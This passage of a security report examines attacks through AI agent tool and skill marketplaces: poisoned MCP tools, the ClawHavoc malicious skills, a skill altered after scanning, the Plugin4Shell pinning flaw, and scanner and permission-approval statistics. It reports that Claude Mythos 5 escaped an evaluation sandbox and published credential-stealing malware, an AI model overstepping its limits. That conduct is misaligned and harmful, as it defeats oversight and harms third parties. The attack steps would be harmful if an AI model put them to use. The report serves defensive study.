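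Tools can also get mixed up without an attacker. In *Security* (2026), a November post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer called AldiPower describes connecting ChatGPT twice to the same MCP server, once through a custom connector and once through the published app. ChatGPT began an action through one connection and continued it through the other without telling the user. The call through the second connection carried a one-time confirmation code issued through the first.

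No data reached a stranger, because both connections led to the same server. Their identical tools may also have made the mistake more likely. Still, the code was meant to prove that the user had approved something in one connection, and the model could carry it into another. A server that uses codes this way for confirmation needs to check which connection each code belongs to.

### How the vendors' replies compare

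Vendors fixed problems most readily when they could identify a specific mistake. Notion's AI assistant, for example, saved its edits to a document before the user approved them, so hostile text could send data out while the approval request was still on the screen. According to PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, outside staff triaged the first report before it reached Notion, which fixed the problem soon after its own staff learned of it.

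GitHub and Supabase had no comparable mistake to correct. Both added automatic measures that let most work continue, such as removing hidden text or wrapping results in warnings, but neither measure reliably stops an instruction written in plain language. Both companies also offered stronger restrictions that could have blocked the demonstrated attack, but left them off by default. Many developers who install these servers would have little use for a GitHub server that ignored strangers' issues or a Supabase server that could not write to the database.

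The vendors are right that the user chose to connect the tools. This argument is strongest for LayerX's attack, where the user had also turned off a warning. It is weaker for Supabase, where a developer could trigger the attack by accepting the server's default settings and asking an ordinary question. Infosecurity Magazine quotes LayerX's Roy Paz calling for a "shared responsibility" model that would make clear who secures which part, but none of the vendors' replies provides one.

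### Which defence would have broken each chain

| Attack | Review of each tool | Confirmation prompt | Limit on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description in Cursor | Yes, if the description can't change later | Only if it shows the full inputs | Yes, if unreviewed servers can't load beside mail or private files |
| GitHub issue | No | Yes, if the user checks each call | Yes, with one repository per session |
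| Supabase ticket | No | Yes, if the user reads each query | Yes, if reading tickets blocks access to private tables |
| Calendar event | Unlikely, since both tools did their jobs | Yes, if the user leaves it on | Yes, if calendar text blocks commands |

An approval prompt could in theory have stopped all four attacks. To stop the GitHub and Supabase attacks, though, a user would have had to notice one odd tool call among many legitimate ones, and Supabase warns that users will tire of checking.

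A limit on combinations doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it has to apply to kinds of access rather than to whole products. A rule that only stopped certain servers from being used together would not have prevented the GitHub and Supabase attacks, because each used a single server.

Such limits can also get in the way of normal work. PromptArmor gives the example of an agent that can read a company's internal articles in Confluence and answer customers' tickets in Zendesk. A customer could plant instructions in a ticket and receive a confidential article in the reply. But support staff might connect the two services so that the agent can use internal articles to answer customers. The company could let the agent draft replies and have a person send them, which would still rely on that person's attention, but only at one step.

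### Why case reports cannot show how common attacks are

Researchers choose which products to test and seldom publish the attempts that fail. Many also work for companies that sell defences. Invariant Labs recommended its own scanner and guardrails in the GitHub report, which was part of flyingpenguin's complaint. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with severity scores and with counts of people "affected", but it doesn't make the demonstration false, especially since Invariant Labs published the full record of what the agent did.

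Most of the reports also describe a successful attack but don't say how many attempts it took. LayerX wrote that its calendar event triggered the flaw reliably but gave no number of trials. Tests do produce success rates. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports a 78.3% success rate for an agent connected to five servers, which it attributes to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42. Such a rate depends on which attacks the testers chose and doesn't measure how often anyone tries them on real users.

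A run of disclosures is also a poor guide to how common attacks are. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days in July 2026, but this may only mean that more researchers were looking. Supabase's statement that no customer had reported a leak is weak evidence that none occurred. Because the host acts with the user's permission, an attack may look normal in the service's logs, and the victim might never find out.

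## Case reports of malicious tools and skills in open marketplaces

In the attacks on GitHub and Supabase, the tools worked as their publishers intended. Other attackers have published harmful tools themselves, in marketplaces where almost anyone could list a tool without review. Some of these cases were tests by security companies, but others involved real attackers and software that people had installed. These cases are a fairer test of marketplace review than the hotel attack, because a malicious tool contains something a reviewer could find.

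### A mail server that copied every message

Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. Its official MCP server lets an assistant send messages, use templates and track campaigns. In September 2025, a developer with the username phanpak had a copy of the server on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16 of the copy, released on 17 September, introduced malicious code.

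The change was a single line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's address. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the line as an instruction to agents. But Koi, which discovered the theft, found the line in the server's code and says an assistant could not detect the extra recipient. A confirmation prompt would therefore have shown users only the recipients they expected. Limits on combining tools would not have stopped the theft either, because it needed neither prompt injection nor a second tool.

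Koi counted 15 clean versions before the malicious one, and a reviewer would have been right to approve any of those 15. Pinning would have protected users better than review, because only those who updated past version 1.0.15 got the malicious code.

A separate record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), supports Koi's main finding. It draws on Google's open-source security team and states that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16 and took email data through blind copies. OSV published the entry on 26 September, nine days after that version's release.

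The scale of the theft is much less certain. Koi guessed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and counted these as 300 organisations. It assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi admits that this is guesswork, and downloads are a poor measure of the number of organisations because one developer or automated system can download a package many times.

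Paubox, an email company, puts total downloads at 1,643, which fits 1,500 a week if the package was available for a little over a week. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. Koi's account instead suggests that the tool had become part of developers' daily work. If ThaiCERT's date is right, developers probably installed the package more because of Postmark's name than because of its own clean record. In that case, checking who may use a company's name would have been more useful than a longer trial period.

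### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. It can run commands, change files and make network requests, and users extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Unit 42 points out that skills are not isolated from the agent's permissions, so whoever wrote an installed skill can act through any account the agent is signed in to.

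In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Secure Blink dates the first wave, of at least 14 malicious skills, to 27–29 January. By 1 February, a second wave had brought the total to more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. Many posed as cryptocurrency bots or productivity tools.

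The skills often looked clean. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, they instructed the agent to download a program from elsewhere and run it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the program in the main campaign looked for browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Much as with a poisoned tool description, the skill itself might contain only text, and the agent did the damage by running commands.

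Researchers have published very different counts:

- Koi's Oren Yomtov, working with his own OpenClaw assistant, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%, according to SC Media. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.
- Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks, as Unit 42 reports.
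- Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* covered 3,984 skills from several marketplaces and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, or about 2% if each was in a different skill.
- VPN Central reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, 677 of them from a single account.

Differences in method explain part of the gap. Koi examined one marketplace in the middle of an attack, while Snyk's sample included other marketplaces and its count covered only confirmed payloads. Snyk also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, but this is not a malware rate because it includes careless mistakes such as exposed passwords.

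The figure of 1,184 is harder to reconcile with Koi's audit, because it would be about two-fifths of all the skills Koi had examined a few days earlier. Attackers may have uploaded hundreds more in those days, or the count may include packages that ClawHub had already removed. VPN Central is also a weaker source than the companies that did the analysis.

All these percentages depend heavily on how many copies a few people uploaded. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's count falls from 341 to six, or about 0.2% of the marketplace. The 12% is the share of skills that were malicious, not the share of developers who were dishonest. The counts also don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill.

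There is good evidence that a large campaign took place. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection*, published on 2 February 2026, reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills from its own detections. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* also analysed the campaign, and Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on the marketplace were spreading a program that steals data from Macs.

### ClawHub's changes in February 2026

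ClawHub required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least a week old, which did little to slow the campaign. If one account really uploaded 677 malicious packages, a limit on uploads from new accounts would have been a greater obstacle.

According to Secure Blink, OpenClaw's creator responded to the discoveries on 2 or 3 February by adding a way for users to report skills. The timing makes it very likely that the discoveries prompted the change. User reports can help remove a skill that people already suspect, but users have little reason to report one that quietly copies passwords, and someone usually has to install a skill before anyone reports it.

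OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to add automated scanning. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security*, dated 6 February 2026, already describes the partnership as a response to the campaign. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* likewise attributes it to the malware on ClawHub, and says it provides "a baseline level of security". ThreatDown adds that many other places to share skills still have no automated scanning, so an attacker whose skill ClawHub rejects can try one of those.

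It is unclear how well the changes worked. *Technical Report* (2026), dated May, states that at least eight malicious skills, each confirmed by hand, were still on ClawHub when it was published. The new scanning may have missed them. However, the report gives the same 13.4% figure as Snyk's study, and Digital Applied was already citing Snyk's audit of 3,984 skills in February. If the report and Snyk's study describe the same audit, the eight skills may have been found before scanning had much effect.

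### A skill that changed after the scan

AIR, a security company that sells its own marketplace and filter for agent add-ons, set out to show how a skill could get past automated scanning. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test, which became public in June 2026. The skill contained no malicious code but sent agents to an outside web address for further content. AIR published it through a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe.

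AIR then changed the content at the address. The skill's own files stayed the same, so they still matched the version that had passed. Agents that followed the link received new instructions, which AIR had designed to be harmless and to collect only the user's email address.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and Constantin attributes the number to the company. In a later post, *Plugin4Shell*, AIR writes that it "seized control" of those agents, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. An agent that gives away an email address may still refuse to run a suspicious program, and the test did not require AIR to find out which agents would refuse.

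The method is credible even without AIR's figures, because criminals on ClawHub had already used clean-looking skills to fetch harmful programs. AIR added the step of changing the content after the scan. If a skill's author can replace the content that was scanned, passing several scanners is little evidence that the skill is safe.

AIR also reports a second attack that requires no new skill. It says that by taking over the repositories behind existing skills, it showed that 925 skills could be hijacked, affecting 134,000 agents. These numbers are also AIR's own. A skill's original author might have passed every identity check, but those checks don't cover whoever controls the repository later.

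Scanners and people can also miss instructions that are in a skill from the start. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers this problem and follows the company's analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. Submissions are not a random sample of marketplace listings, so they are better suited to studying techniques than to estimating how common malware is. Trent mentions research in which a short hidden passage in a skill file led an agent to send out SSH keys. Skills use Markdown, a text format that can contain comments, which are hidden on the formatted page a person reads but remain in the raw file a model reads.

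### Plugin4Shell and the missing check on pinned plugins

Coding agents already had a defence against a publisher who changes a plugin after review. A marketplace can pin each plugin to a Git commit, which is a saved snapshot of its code identified by a 40-character hash. If anyone changes the code, the new commit has a different hash, so the host should be able to install exactly the version that the marketplace reviewed.

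On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that four coding agents did not check whether they had received that version. It named the flaw Plugin4Shell and listed Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI as affected. For the first three, the attack depends on Git branches, which are named lines of development that can point to new code at any time. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, sets out the sequence AIR described:

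1. The attacker submits a harmless plugin, which passes review.
2. The attacker makes a harmless update, and the marketplace pins the plugin to the new commit.
3. The attacker creates a branch whose name is that commit's hash, puts malicious code in it and makes it the repository's default branch.
4. The host updates the plugin and asks Git for the hash. Git treats the hash as a branch name first, so it supplies the attacker's code.
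5. The host reports that it has installed the pinned version.

Gemini CLI had a variant of the same fault. It fetched the right commit but then referred to it as FETCH_HEAD, Git's internal name for whatever was last fetched. An attacker could name a default branch FETCH_HEAD so that Git supplied that branch instead of the commit.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the user would not have to click anything. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the first version of the attack works only on plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. AIR says millions of agents are vulnerable, but many users of those agents may never have installed a plugin from outside GitHub.

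*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that, to fix the flaw, the host only has to check which commit it has installed and stop if that differs from the pinned commit. A marketplace cannot make this check for the host. It could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude hosting services the agents officially support and would not help with Gemini CLI's variant of the flaw.

AIR reported the flaw to all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared its account with their public records in late September:

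| Host | Response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | Changelog lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google has moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI |

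OpenAI's changelog entry is the best outside support for AIR's account because it describes the check that AIR said was missing. For Claude Code, the evidence is Anthropic's confirmation to AIR on 17 June that version 2.1.179 contains the fix. Anthropic acted quickly, but a company that chooses updates by reading the release notes would not have known that this update mattered.

According to Sakis, GitHub replied that its site blocks branch names of this kind. That protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other sources. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool describes a pinned installation as unaffected when a branch moves, so users had good reason to assume that the tool checked. Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, so anyone who keeps using it remains exposed.

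As of 18 September, none of the four companies had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number, so security teams that track vulnerabilities by CVE number could easily have missed it.

### What correct pinning still leaves open

A host that checks its pins properly would stop the branch trick and protect existing users when someone takes over a repository and changes the code. It would not have stopped AIR's June test, because the pinned files linked to content that was never part of the commit. Pinning a plugin also does not keep a remote MCP server's responses to it from changing (Red Hat, 2026).

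Pinning also delays good updates. Users who pinned postmark-mcp to an early version would have avoided the theft, but doing the same with Claude Code would have left them with the Plugin4Shell flaw. A marketplace that pins plugins therefore has to review new versions promptly, or its users will go without security fixes.

A ban on remote content would cover much of what pinning misses. Chrome does not let browser extensions run code from outside the reviewed package. A similar rule for skills would have prohibited the downloads in the ClawHavoc campaign and the changing instructions in AIR's test. It would not have affected postmark-mcp, whose malicious line of code was inside the package.

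The rule is harder to apply to skills than to browser extensions. An extension's remote code is usually a recognisable program, whereas a model can treat any text it reads as an instruction. Many skills have good reasons to send an agent to current documentation, but someone could later plant a command on those pages. A marketplace could require skills to include any instructions they need and let the agent fetch other pages only as information. The host would then still have to keep the model from obeying those pages, which is the original prompt injection problem. Blocking downloaded programs is more practical because the host can refuse to run a file that was not in the reviewed package, although coding agents often need to download and run software.

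Repeated scanning does not require such a ban, but it has to examine the content that changes. Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp because the new version behaved differently from the old ones. OpenAI's daily scans of tool definitions also check for changes, but a scan of AIR's skill would have found the same files every day. A scanner would have to follow the skill's link each time to detect the change. Even then, the attacker could serve a harmless page to the scanner and the malicious one to agents.

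### Removing a tool from infected computers

When Koi contacted the developer of postmark-mcp, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That prevented new downloads, but copies already on people's computers could still send him their email. Koi told users to uninstall the package, check their mail logs and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

Even fast removal can come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that during a security evaluation its model Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet and published a credential-stealing package on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Trent reports that PyPI's defences removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, and credentials stolen from it gave access to further systems. PyPI is a general software registry, not an AI tool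 marketplace, but any marketplace that can only delete a listing has the same problem.

Deleting the tool may not be enough either. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what an agent does in later sessions. Trent gives a related example, the Shai-Hulud malware family, which adds a hook to Claude Code's settings so that its code runs whenever a session starts. The hook is stored outside the package, so it can remain after the user uninstalls the package. OpenAI's ban on hooks in its public directory would not catch this, because the malware writes the hook after installation.

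The host can clean up after a malicious plugin more easily than the marketplace can, because it runs on the user's computer and can detect which plugins are installed. A host that updates plugins automatically could use the same connection to disable a malicious one and warn the user. It would also have to check its own settings for changes the plugin had made, and the user would still need to replace any stolen credentials.

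## What counts of whole marketplaces show

To find out how many listings could take part in an attack, researchers have collected tools by the thousand and analysed them together. Their headline figures run from well under 1% to more than half, mostly because they count three different things:

- **Risky powers.** The tool can do something an attacker would find useful. A mail server that can send messages has a risky power, as almost any useful mail server does.
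- **Flaws.** An honest developer made a mistake that an attacker can exploit, for example by hiding a command in a file name.
- **Malice.** Someone built the tool to do harm, as with the copy of Postmark's server that stole email.

The hotel attack needs only risky powers, so a marketplace with no flaws and no malicious tools could still supply everything it requires.

### Plugins and custom GPTs in 2023 and 2024

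Iqbal and colleagues audited the 2023 ChatGPT plugins and categorized the possible attacks, but did not measure how common each was. They considered how the platform, third-party developers and users could each use their capabilities to attack the others, then looked for plugins in ChatGPT's store that showed the potential for such attacks.

For *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024), Yan, Ren and colleagues collected all 1,038 plugins then in the store and tried to open each one's manifest at its standard web address. Anyone could open 368 of these files, although OpenAI wanted parts of them hidden from users. The researchers then sent requests to the plugins' servers from outside ChatGPT. 173 plugins returned usable data, which the researchers classed as broken access control. However, 141 of the 173 had declared that they used no authentication, which may be harmless if a plugin only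 looks up public information such as the weather.

The team reported its findings to OpenAI and repeated the checks on 9 April 2024, the store's last day:

| Problem | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest open to anyone | 368 | 282 |
| Details shown to users differ from those given to OpenAI | 69 | 61 |
| Server answers outsiders, no authentication declared | 141 | 89 |
| Server answers outsiders despite declaring authentication | 24 | 17 |
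| Server answers outsiders who use a leaked token | 8 | 5 |

*Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024), a master's thesis on the same test, treats the lower numbers as security improvements. That is hard to establish because the researchers had no comparison group of unreported plugins. OpenAI's security team acknowledged the findings but called them out of scope, and the researchers never learned whether the team had told the developers. With the store about to close, some developers may also have switched off their servers, which the second check would have counted as an improvement.

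*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined the actions that builders had added to custom GPTs. Among GPTs with actions, 5.65% used Zapier's and 3.50% used one from AdIntelli, an advertising service. The study also found two actions that could load other third-party actions while running. If a GPT used one of these two, a reviewer who checked only its attached actions would not have seen everything it could reach.

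### Servers with risky powers

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the source code of 2,562 servers listed on the website MCP Market for calls that use four kinds of resource. A server can appear in more than one row:

| Resource | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
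| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

The study calls these "threats", but a server that fetches a web page has to use the network. The search could also overcount by matching code that no tool ever runs, or undercount because it skipped third-party libraries, which may give a server further powers.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, came closer to measuring cross-tool risk. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers and looked for ones that could form part of a data theft. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, three reviewers checked its work, and the team then ran the candidates in a real host. Of 5,666 tools that looked risky on paper, 1,062 (8.7% of the whole sample) proved able to do at least one of three jobs:

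- 487 could bring in outside text.
- 406 could read private data.
- 190 could send data out.

The lethal trifecta combines three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data and sending data out. Only two servers could do all three alone, so a reviewer who looked at one server at a time would almost never see a complete attack. Yet choosing one tool for each ability gives more than 37 million possible chains. Most of these will never be installed together, and many would not work, but no marketplace could review them all.

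The researchers built ten chains from popular tools, turned off confirmations in Cursor and tried each chain ten times. Nine chains stole data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that always failed required the model to scrape a web page, then read work plans, then name a music collection, and little linked those steps. In a separate test of one chain across five hosts, the attack failed every time with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet but usually succeeded with DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may behave differently.

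The 8.7% figure is probably too low for the tools in the sample. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not easily get, and others did not run reliably, so the researchers could not confirm what those servers' tools could do. The sample was also small compared with the 1,328,233 tool specifications that *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) had extracted from 17 marketplaces by October 2026.

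Turning off confirmations made the test easier for the attacker, but many applications work that way. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 62.8% of the applications it examined let an enabled tool run without asking the user. About a fifth of the sample were tools for building or testing AI systems, so the 62.8% figure does not measure the share of ordinary users who are unprotected.

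### Servers with flaws

In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) traced data through the code of 15,452 server repositories, looking for input that reaches a dangerous operation and outside content that reaches a tool's output. One text editor server put a folder path into a system command after checking only that the path was absolute, so an attacker who could influence the path could add their own command.

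The analysis produced 549 groups of suspected flaws. After manual review, the researchers confirmed 118 flaws in 87 servers, or 0.6% of the repositories. Of the confirmed flaws, 111 let an attacker run code. The researchers set a high standard of proof because they intended to report the flaws to developers, and their method did not look for poisoned descriptions, so the true share of servers with a security flaw is probably higher.

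*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) draws on 67,057 server listings collected from six registries in June and July 2025. Some listings pointed to the same repository, so that total may include duplicates. Li and Gao ran a rule-based code scanner on servers from four of the registries and flagged 833, about 2.7% of those whose tools they could extract. When they checked 41 flagged servers by hand, four were false alarms.

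*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), which covers the official MCP registry in August 2026, reports the highest of the three rates. A scanner found at least one high-severity problem in 11.1% of the 14,353 servers whose code was available. The most common problem was accepting network connections without a login. Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% to be real. For command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a command, seven of 42 were real. Correcting for these errors lowered the rate from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

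The rates of 0.6%, 2.7% and 7.6% are compatible because the studies used different criteria. Kraishan's study counts missing logins, which the data-flow analysis does not cover, and a pattern match requires much less proof than a flaw that a person has traced through the code.

Li and Gao also found weaknesses that no scan of a server's code would reveal. 212 listings pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose usernames a stranger could register, and 304 pointed to accounts whose owners had changed their usernames, leaving the old ones free. Anyone who registered one of these usernames could put a different server behind an existing listing.

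They also tested four hosts. When two servers each offered a tool called "send_email", Cursor used the one listed first in its settings, even if the model had chosen the other. A malicious server could therefore receive a message meant for a legitimate one without any prompt injection. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour but classed it as a functional issue.

A search for poisoned tool descriptions in the same study found 18 suspicious servers, most of them demonstrations. Such attacks may have been rare in mid-2025, but the search relied on phrases similar to "ignore previous instructions" and on attention-grabbing labels, so it would have missed a description that gave false advice in ordinary language.

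### How quickly a count goes out of date

A server can change soon after a researcher or reviewer checks it. Kraishan compared versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. In 370 cases, a server kept its name but moved to a different host. This count does not distinguish a developer who changes hosting company from an attacker who has taken over a server. The registry does not record tool definitions, so it would not show a newly poisoned one.

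*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days. Over 30 days, 11.9% of listings changed in some way, and 3.3% changed their description. The 3.3% figure is much lower than Kraishan's because it includes servers that never published a second version and covers a shorter period. The descriptions are the registry's own summaries of up to 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that a model reads.

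Bharti also tested whether reviewers could save time by rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often. This would catch about 20% of later description changes among servers they had already seen. Bharti instead recommends checking a description whenever its digital fingerprint changes, along with regular scans of the full registry. OpenAI's daily scan also responds to changes, and it covers the tool definitions that Bharti could not observe.

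Servers also disappear. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 active servers on the open internet, and 193 of them were missing from the next check three days later.

### Skills with flaws and skills shown to be malicious

Studies of skills have found vulnerabilities far more often than confirmed malice. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 skills in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, as *SkillProbe* (2026) reports. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 (0.16%) were malicious. One group was responsible for more than half of the malicious activity. Marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

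Both studies could count only what was still online. *Agent Skills in the Wild* warns that marketplaces or users may already have removed many malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills, which is a minimum because its researchers did not have time to manually review everything their detectors had flagged. The 76 include copies that attackers published under other names.

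### Three scanners, three different lists

*Context Matters* (2026) notes that marketplaces' automatic scanners flag so many skills that either many are malicious or many of the flags are false alarms.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

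| Scanner | What it checks | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Code and text, for patterns such as exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) |

More than half the marketplace's skills, 35,600 in all, were flagged by at least one of three scanners. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

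For each pair of scanners, the researchers divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scanners agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| Pair | Shared flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 6.5% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 9.4% | 0.045 |
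| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 10.4% | 0.082 |

VirusTotal and static analysis flagged 586 of the same skills. If each had flagged as many skills as it did, but at random, they would have had about 343 in common.

The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. ClawHub's final verdict comes from a language model that uses the scanners' results along with details such as who published the skill. It rated 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, but SkillSpector had flagged three-quarters of the suspicious ones. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it. One such skill, a genuine TV controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer, could also take commands through Telegram but did not make this clear.

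If ClawHub blocked only the skills that all three scanners flag, it would catch at most 14 of the 206. Blocking every skill with at least one flag would remove more than half the marketplace and still miss the 50 of the 206 that no scanner flagged. But no person checked the verdicts in the published data, so these figures measure agreement with ClawHub's model, not how many malicious skills each scanner catches.

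### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious listings are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 listings and its scanner flags 90% of the malicious ones and 5% of the honest ones. One column below shows a quiet marketplace where 0.3% of listings are malicious, close to the share in ClawHub's verdicts. The other uses 12%, the share Koi found during the ClawHavoc campaign.

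| | Quiet marketplace | During a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious listings | 30 | 1,200 |
| Malicious listings flagged | 27 | 1,080 |
| Honest listings flagged | about 499 | 440 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 95% | 29% |

In general, the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of listings that are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious listings the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of honest listings it flags. When *p* is very small, *f* matters far more than *s*. In the quiet marketplace, raising *s* from 90% to 100% would find only three more malicious listings, while cutting *f* from 5% to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms from about 499 to 10.

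A reviewer in the quiet marketplace would examine about 19 flagged listings to find one that was malicious. That review may be worthwhile, but automatically blocking every flagged listing would shut out hundreds of honest developers.

Requiring two scanners to agree would remove false alarms on ClawHub, but it would also discard most of the correct ones. VirusTotal and SkillSpector could have agreed on at most 14 of the 206 skills rated malicious. Requiring agreement would work better if the scanners' errors were independent. Two such scanners with the rates above would jointly flag 24 malicious listings and only 25 honest ones.

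### No measured effect of a rule change

None of these studies measured a marketplace before and after it changed a rule. The repeated check of the 2023 plugins followed a report to OpenAI, not a new rule. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens exposed on the registry mcp.so, five of them still valid, and told the registry. They received no reply, but when they checked again they found only one token, which had expired. The owners may have removed the others themselves. Bharti followed one registry over time but did not test the effect of any rule.

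*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) comes closest to comparing rules. It covers 6,309 skills on two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, which control publication differently. The marketplaces also attract different publishers, who average 1.7 listings each on ClawHub and 4.1 on skillsmp, so a difference in risk might have nothing to do with the rules. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (November 2026) still described changes in skills over time as "under-explored".

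A convincing test would run the same scanner on copies of a marketplace from before and after the change, including listings the marketplace had since removed. It would also make the same comparison for a marketplace that kept its old rules.

Without such a test, the drop in ClawHub's figures is easy to misread as the effect of scanning alone. Koi found that 12% of skills were malicious before automated scanning began, and by ClawHub's own verdicts the share was 0.3% at the end of May. Scanning may well have helped, but the marketplace had also grown to about 24 times the size, the two counts used different methods, and the May data left out skills that were no longer public. Outside the ClawHavoc campaign, the share Koi found was already very low.

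## How well people judge permission requests

Every marketplace leaves some decisions to its users, such as whether to approve a tool call. Unlike scanners and reviewers, users know what they wanted the assistant to do, so they could catch attacks that review misses. To do so, they have to read the approval request and recognise when it is harmful.

### Android's install screens

For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 find and install apps on their own phones. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users had to either accept them all or cancel.

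In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People may exaggerate their caution, so the researchers ran the laboratory sessions without mentioning security. Of the 24 people with usable observations, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but did not look, and ten had never noticed them. Three of the ten who knew about them but did not look said they had stopped reading them.

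People who read the list did not always understand it. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card as answered correctly.

One in five laboratory participants could describe an installation they had cancelled because of the app's permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews, which most users read. Reviews can work for an app that thousands of people install, but not for a single tool call in one person's conversation with an assistant, because nobody else sees it.

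Android later moved to asking when an app needs access, and AI agents mostly ask at that point too.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

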